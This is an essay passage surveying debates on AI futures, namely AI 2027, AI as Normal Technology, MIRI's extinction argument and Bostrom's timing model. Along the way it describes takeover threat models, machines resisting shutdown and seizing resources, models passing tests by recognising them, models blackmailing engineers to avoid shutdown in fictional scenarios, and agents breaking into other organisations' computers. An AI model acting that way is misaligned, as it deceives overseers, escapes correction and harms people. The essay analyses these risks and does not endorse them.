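They also clarified in August that their forecasts now assume progress goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. If a government does step in, a missed date will no longer prove the forecast wrong. So far, they have graded only the part of the scenario before the committee's vote. An accurate account of coding in 2026 is some evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but very little about whether it will kill anyone.

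### Two endings, four combinations

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which nearly everyone dies and another in which superintelligence serves its makers. Lifland's reasons for writing two don't imply that these are the only possible outcomes. Although the authors thought extinction more likely, they wanted to show what success might look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain. They also tried to write a more reliable route to success, with a longer slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics believable.

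The two endings differ both in whether the committee races or slows down and in whether the machines turn out to have good or bad aims. These are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations, but the story covers only a careful committee that succeeds and a reckless one that fails. A reckless committee could be lucky, and a careful one could fail. Lifland said that success in the slowdown ending was far from assured. Other factors, such as how well the company protects its models from theft, would add more branches.

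The happier ending is not clearly transcendence either. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power". If a few people permanently control a superintelligence, everyone else's future depends on how they behave. Bostrom might call this ending a flawed realisation, while Lifland discusses it as a success.

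*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, published in July 2026, describes a middle course as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, America and China agree to prevent runaway self-improvement, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They use the extra years to solve alignment and spread power more widely. Even this cautious plan would bring enormous upheaval, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

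### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also doubt that anyone can put useful probabilities on extinction, offered an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, through familiar institutions, and that people can keep control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

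Their argument depends on separating four stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations change the way they work. Only the early stages can move at the speed of AI research. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers, which took decades. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly, because its mistakes can ruin lives. In this future, no single committee vote decides the outcome, and governments do best by making society resilient, for example by improving the security of ordinary software.

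*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* disagree less than their titles suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several of the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. They disagree about how soon anyone will build it. The evidence so far is mixed. Company revenue is ahead of the forecast, which suggests that people are adopting AI quickly, but a business can buy a lot of AI before it reorganises its work.

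Governments have tended to prepare for several futures at once. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030. In one, powerful open-source systems behave unpredictably. In others, automation disrupts the workforce, criminals exploit a badly regulated "Wild West", or people come to depend on a very capable system that they may not be able to control. In the last, AI disappoints. The office built these from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. Even two settings for each would give 32 combinations, so the five scenarios leave out most of the possibilities.

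*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes a similar approach. Its five scenarios range from a new AI winter, in which progress and funding dry up, to an intelligence explosion. Policy-makers can check a proposed law against each scenario and keep the parts that help in several. The report cites the energy company Shell and the United Nations climate panel among its models. Its scenarios are less precise than *AI 2027* and so harder to test, but policy-makers can act without first deciding which one is most likely. A law that works in all five may still fail in a future the report doesn't cover.

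### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Every detail makes a story less probable. Lifland thinks the particular goals that *AI 2027* gives its machines had perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right. If the goals had a 15 per cent chance and the year a 20 per cent chance, and the two were independent, the chance of both being right would be only 3 per cent. Further details, such as the spies and the biological weapon, would lower it more. Because AI might take over in many other ways, finding one of these details absurd doesn't refute the broader claim that it might do so, and finding them convincing is no more reason to believe it.

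Leaving out everything unlikely is also a mistake. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, but it has an 84 per cent chance of happening at least once over the five years that *AI 2027* covers. A realistic scenario should therefore contain some strange events, even though each one will probably be wrong. Lifland thinks the team included too few.

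Readers easily confuse a story's vividness with its probability. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then considered the victory it had imagined more likely. Philip Tetlock describes a similar effect among experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After working through detailed scenarios for Canada and Japan, they gave the various outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected.

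Vivid disasters also attract attention that duller ones might deserve. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, J. D. Vance. A story in which police statistics slowly become meaningless would probably not find a similar audience. Even Kasirzadeh, who writes about gradual harm, ends with blackouts on three continents. Kuhlemann noticed this bias in the choice of "sexy" risks, and it is a poor guide for governments deciding where a small amount of money would do the most good.

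The evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions is thin. Shell's planners described an oil supply crisis shortly before the one in 1973, and consultants have cited their success ever since. But nobody knows what Shell would have done without the exercise, and companies whose scenarios were useless have little reason to publicise them. In a controlled experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that management students who went through a scenario-planning process were less easily swayed by how a problem was worded. This benefit is real but modest, and a classroom exercise is very different from a decision about superintelligence.

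The best argument for detailed scenarios may be that their authors learn from writing them. Lifland's team learned how hard it was to write a believable slowdown only when they had to decide what each government would do. Their mistake about China also became clear because they had given dates, and nobody could have found such a mistake in Tegmark's list.

The effect on everyone else is harder to judge. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, so he has an audience in Washington. Officials who read the story might conclude that a race is dangerous and seek an agreement with China, or they might equally conclude that China is about to steal America's best model and there is no time to slow down.

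## Why do some researchers still expect either extinction or a very good future?

*AI 2027* has two endings, partly because a single one would have made the forecast look too certain. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expect one extreme or the other for a different reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any superintelligence people could build at present would kill everyone, though a far more skilful civilisation might build one that gave humanity a wonderful future.

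Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It concerns a machine built "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in a Lawfare review, and with anything like the present understanding of AI. Adler points out in a review of the book that they do not consider the problem insoluble, but they worry that people may get only one attempt at solving it.

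### From training to extinction

Engineers choose a learning procedure for a modern AI instead of writing its goals. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want on the training examples. MIRI's *The Problem*, which makes the same argument, calls such systems "grown" rather than designed. Engineers can observe the system's behaviour but cannot read its goals off the numbers, and different goals might produce the same behaviour during training.

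MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it did not give people that goal. It gave them desires such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. MIRI expects a machine to acquire similar stand-ins for what its trainers rewarded, and expects that pursuing them will no longer produce what the trainers wanted once the machine has many more options. The comparison is imperfect because nobody supervised evolution. Developers can look for cases where the stand-ins lead to unwanted behaviour and retrain the machine, as long as it is too weak to stop them.

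In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defended his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If he is right, then intelligence alone would not lead a machine to see that its goal was pointless and choose a better one, though MIRI's founders had assumed roughly that in 2000. For example, a chess program looks for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will find the quickest way to lose, and improving the search will make the program lose faster.

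The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a machine could have. It does not imply that a machine trained on human writing is as likely to have the goal of making paperclips as a humane goal. Yudkowsky and Soares need the comparison with evolution, or a similar argument, to show that bad goals are likely.

They also rely on what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. MIRI imagines a machine whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. It is more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it controls more energy and materials, so it has reason to pursue these things even without an instinct for self-preservation. The reasoning works best for goals that are never finished. A machine whose only goal was to get the ball to the top by noon might resist interference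 until then, but would have little reason to acquire vast resources. Companies, however, want machines that can carry out long projects, and MIRI thinks that doing this well is almost the same thing as stubbornly pursuing a goal.

A machine like that could kill people to use the air, water and sunlight they depend on, or to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Even if it ignored them, its factories could multiply so fast that their waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI thinks people should picture it as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work 10,000 times as fast as humans and do about 200 years of thinking every week, though MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down.

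Developers normally correct their mistakes by trial and error. But a machine with bad goals, like the influence-seeking systems Christiano described, has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to take over. The decisive test therefore comes when it has that strength, and developers can't repeat the test if the machine fails it.

In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier complains of premises "that aren't fully explained". The claim that there is only one attempt seems to need more explanation. It requires a fairly sharp boundary between machines that cannot take over and machines that can. If there were a long period in which machines could do serious damage but not take over, people would have several failures to learn from.

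### Why would there be so little in between?

Even a machine with mostly alien goals might leave people something. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that cared very slightly about humanity could leave the Earth its share and still use almost all of the light.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the machine would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. One that granted every wish might grant a wish for humanity's destruction. Another might edit people to make them more agreeable, as people might edit agonising parasites out of nature. A third might govern humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A fourth might copy everyone's brain into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first person to master the system could then become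 a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, but they expect that the machine would not care at all.

The illustrations fit poorly with the two-outcome view, because in most of them people survive without flourishing. The more ways machines could care about humanity badly, the more possible futures there are between extinction and transcendence. Yudkowsky and Soares can rule out those futures only if machines will care about humanity either not at all or almost perfectly.

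They argue that great engineering skill would lead to a very good future and that anything less would lead to extinction. They imagine a machine that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day for ever. They consider this implausible, because engineers who could get that close could almost surely hold the machine back until they had finished. They also suggest that skilled engineers could aim a machine at whatever people are trying to do, instead of listing every human value. If the machine also accepted correction, the engineers could fix their remaining mistakes.

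This is a better defence of the two-outcome view than the claim that most goals are deadly, but it assumes that skilled engineers will be allowed to finish their work. A company with a rival one month behind might release a machine it knew was slightly flawed.

The very good future they hope for is transcendence. In another answer in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they endorse one day building minds that surpass humanity, and object only to killing everyone in the process.

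Others hold a similar view but are less sure that things will go badly. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* expects AI takeover and extinction by default but puts the odds of a much better future at roughly 25 to 30 per cent. That future requires international agreements that let countries check one another's hardware, and a democratic process for choosing the AI systems' values. He expects one extreme or the other because a handful of superintelligent systems would control nearly everything, from robot armies to the information people see.

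In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom said his outlook was more polarised than that of the experts he had surveyed, and he thought an extremely good or extremely bad result somewhat more likely than a balanced one. He reasoned that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead, after which its goals would shape everything else. His claim is modest, since someone who gives a balanced result a 40 per cent chance could agree with it.

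### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what people now alive should want if they care about the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like dangerous surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will follow within decades. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would reduce the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the machine immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

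(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

In Bostrom's model, superintelligence either kills everyone or lets them live another 1,400 years. A high risk of extinction is acceptable in the model mainly because that gain is so large. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on a reasonable chance of very long lives, but adding a middle outcome need not change it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of extinction, a 15 per cent chance that people live for their usual remaining 40 years, and a 5 per cent chance that they live for another 1,400. The average is 76 years, which is still well above 40.

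In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to develop the machine quickly but then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. In one model, they also test the machine, and its probability of failing each test equals its probability of causing a catastrophe.

MIRI would dispute that assumption. Suppose a machine is equally likely to have a 5 per cent or a 50 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, and it passes three tests. If dangerous machines fail as often as Bostrom assumes, the chance that its risk is 5 per cent rises from 50 to 87 per cent. If a machine with the higher risk would recognise the tests and always pass, that chance instead falls to 46 per cent. A pause is therefore worth much less if the machine can tell when people are testing it.

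*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it made extinction less likely. When he posted the paper online, he stressed that an overall judgement about the best timing would have to include factors he had not covered. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances, even though, at 58, he has more to gain from speed than most people by Bostrom's reckoning.

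### Altman's gentle singularity

The best-known optimistic forecast is much less extreme. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started, but that the change was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. When he announced the essay, he quoted a sentence he was proud of: "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly" (reprinted in Windows Central).

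Altman was therefore predicting continuous improvement, with transcendence as an option. He thought some people might eventually connect their brains to computers while many others carried on much as before. Vinge's best case similarly divided people into those who changed and those who stayed as they were. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was thinking about what would come after superintelligence, the first time in more than a decade that he had considered "the next thing".

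In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Even if machines improve only a little every month, they may still become able to take over, and people used to small changes may be less likely to notice.

Some optimists go further and expect aligned superintelligence to solve all of humanity's other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the name "all or nothing" for the view that combines this expectation with the belief that unaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity. The paper rejects this view because an obedient superintelligence might help its owner seize power, and new weapons might arrive before any aligned superintelligence exists to defend against them. People may also need to agree to share power before the intelligence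 explosion, because they may be unable to do so afterwards.

They also doubt that people could make decisions fast enough. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. A civilisation with perfectly aligned machines could still make a rushed mistake, and it might survive but have a future well short of the best.

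### Could several machines restrain one another?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about a single dominant AI called Sable. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they explain that small differences can have very large effects, as in a nuclear chain reaction near its critical point. They think the first machine to cross a similar threshold would probably pull ahead. But they do not insist on this, since several machines could also cooperate to take everything from people.

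Machines that had to live with one another would need rules, though, and those rules might protect people too. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that property is secure because each owner expects the others to respect it. Machines that seized people's property would weaken that expectation and endanger their own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People and machines could then make many small, profitable deals, which over time would be worth more to both sides than a fight. Salib and Goldstein say these rights would not prevent every conflict. MacAskill told Wiblin that developers should also pay superintelligent machines for their work and train them to be very averse to risk. Such a machine might prefer a modest, reliable income to a risky attempt to rule the world.

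MIRI replies that trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking. Suppose a field can either feed a worker who produces £10 of value for the machine each day or hold computers that produce £1,000. A machine that could easily seize the field would gain far more by doing so. Once people had cars, they no longer needed most of their horses and turned many of them into glue. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around, and that nobody yet knows how to make an AI feel that way about people.

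Shared rules might not help either. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the supplement, observes that humans kept property secure among themselves even though they never respected the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, often ignored that of people from other cultures. That is a good reply to Assadi, but AIs may have more reason than humans did to worry about whose property the rules protect. Each model will soon be obsolete, so a rule that lets stronger machines rob weaker owners could be used against it within months.

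If these arrangements worked, people would survive on income from what they own, in an economy that no longer depended on them. Some might become extremely rich while others had nothing, so peace between people and machines would not be enough to make the future very good.

### Would people learn from accidents?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that smaller disasters would show people what was wrong before anyone built a machine that could take over. They compare AI with Apollo 1, whose crew died in a fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot examine a failure this way, and instead retrain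 the system until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

These researchers also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. If a terrorist used AI to create a plague, AI companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against plagues. After Covid-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic.

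In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response to existing warnings as a collective shrug, but that description has since become less accurate. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly accused the company and OpenAI, his former employer, of racing towards a technology that could cause extinction. The accusation received more than 170 million views within days, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. Klainerman, who thinks the fear of extinction is unwarranted, considers the reaction a panic. The episode shows that a warning can get attention, but public alarm does not provide the technical understanding that NASA had.

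### Why each side can cite the evidence of 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on whether alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in the training. Models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. When the researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misconduct on one test of this kind fell to about zero. Training on cases closely resembling the test also improved the score, but it did not improve the results of separate audits.

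In another experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents.

An optimist can say that researchers are learning what makes training carry over to new situations. Teaching a model to reason about other people's dilemmas worked better than drilling it on the test, and Li and colleagues substantially reduced misconduct with their documents. A pessimist can answer that the drilled models would have looked safe to anyone who checked only the test. If two models can learn different values from the same training, doing well on that training does not show which values a model has.

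AI agents also misbehaved outside their tests in 2026, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. People discovered the intrusions and were able to respond. Optimists see this as the process of correction that Yudkowsky and Soares thought unlikely to work, while pessimists think people survived because the agents were too weak to do worse, and that some of the same behaviour in a much stronger machine would be fatal.

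Both readings are possible because nobody has tested a machine that could take over the world. Even so, developers have some influence over how a model behaves in new situations, because training can change behaviour well beyond the examples used. But good scores on a familiar test are not enough to establish that a model is safe.

### Two claims that can come apart

These experiments are evidence about whether extinction is likely, but much weaker evidence about whether there are outcomes between extinction and a very good future. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act soon. They could assign most of the remaining probability, which is less than 10 per cent, to dismal survival in a machine's simulation without changing their estimate of extinction. Someone who gave extinction a 5 per cent chance and transcendence the other 95 would hold a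 strict two-outcome view, despite being far more optimistic than MIRI's leaders.

The claim that extinction is likely also needs a different argument from the claim that no outcome between extinction and a very good future is plausible. Extinction is likely if training gives machines unpredictable goals and most such goals lead them to take what people need. Outcomes in between can be ruled out only if engineers who avoid extinction nearly always get the machine's aims almost exactly right, and whoever controls it then uses it well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the assumption that whoever controls the machine will use it well, but doesn't deny that unaligned machines might kill everyone.

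Klainerman rejects an earlier step in the argument for extinction, because he doubts that AI will soon sustain its own improvement. He points out that chemists have made many of the components of a living cell but, after seventy years of work, still cannot make them sustain one another. Progress on parts of AI research may be misleading in the same way. If he is right, machines could become extremely useful without becoming superintelligent, and the outcome would again be neither extinction nor a very good future. However, his comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can keep supplying whatever the machines lack, and AI research may speed up long before it can run without people.

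Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want a long period in which the world neither ends nor is transformed. MIRI thinks several generations of researchers might have to work on alignment before governments could safely lift the halt it wants, so some people might live their whole lives during the halt.
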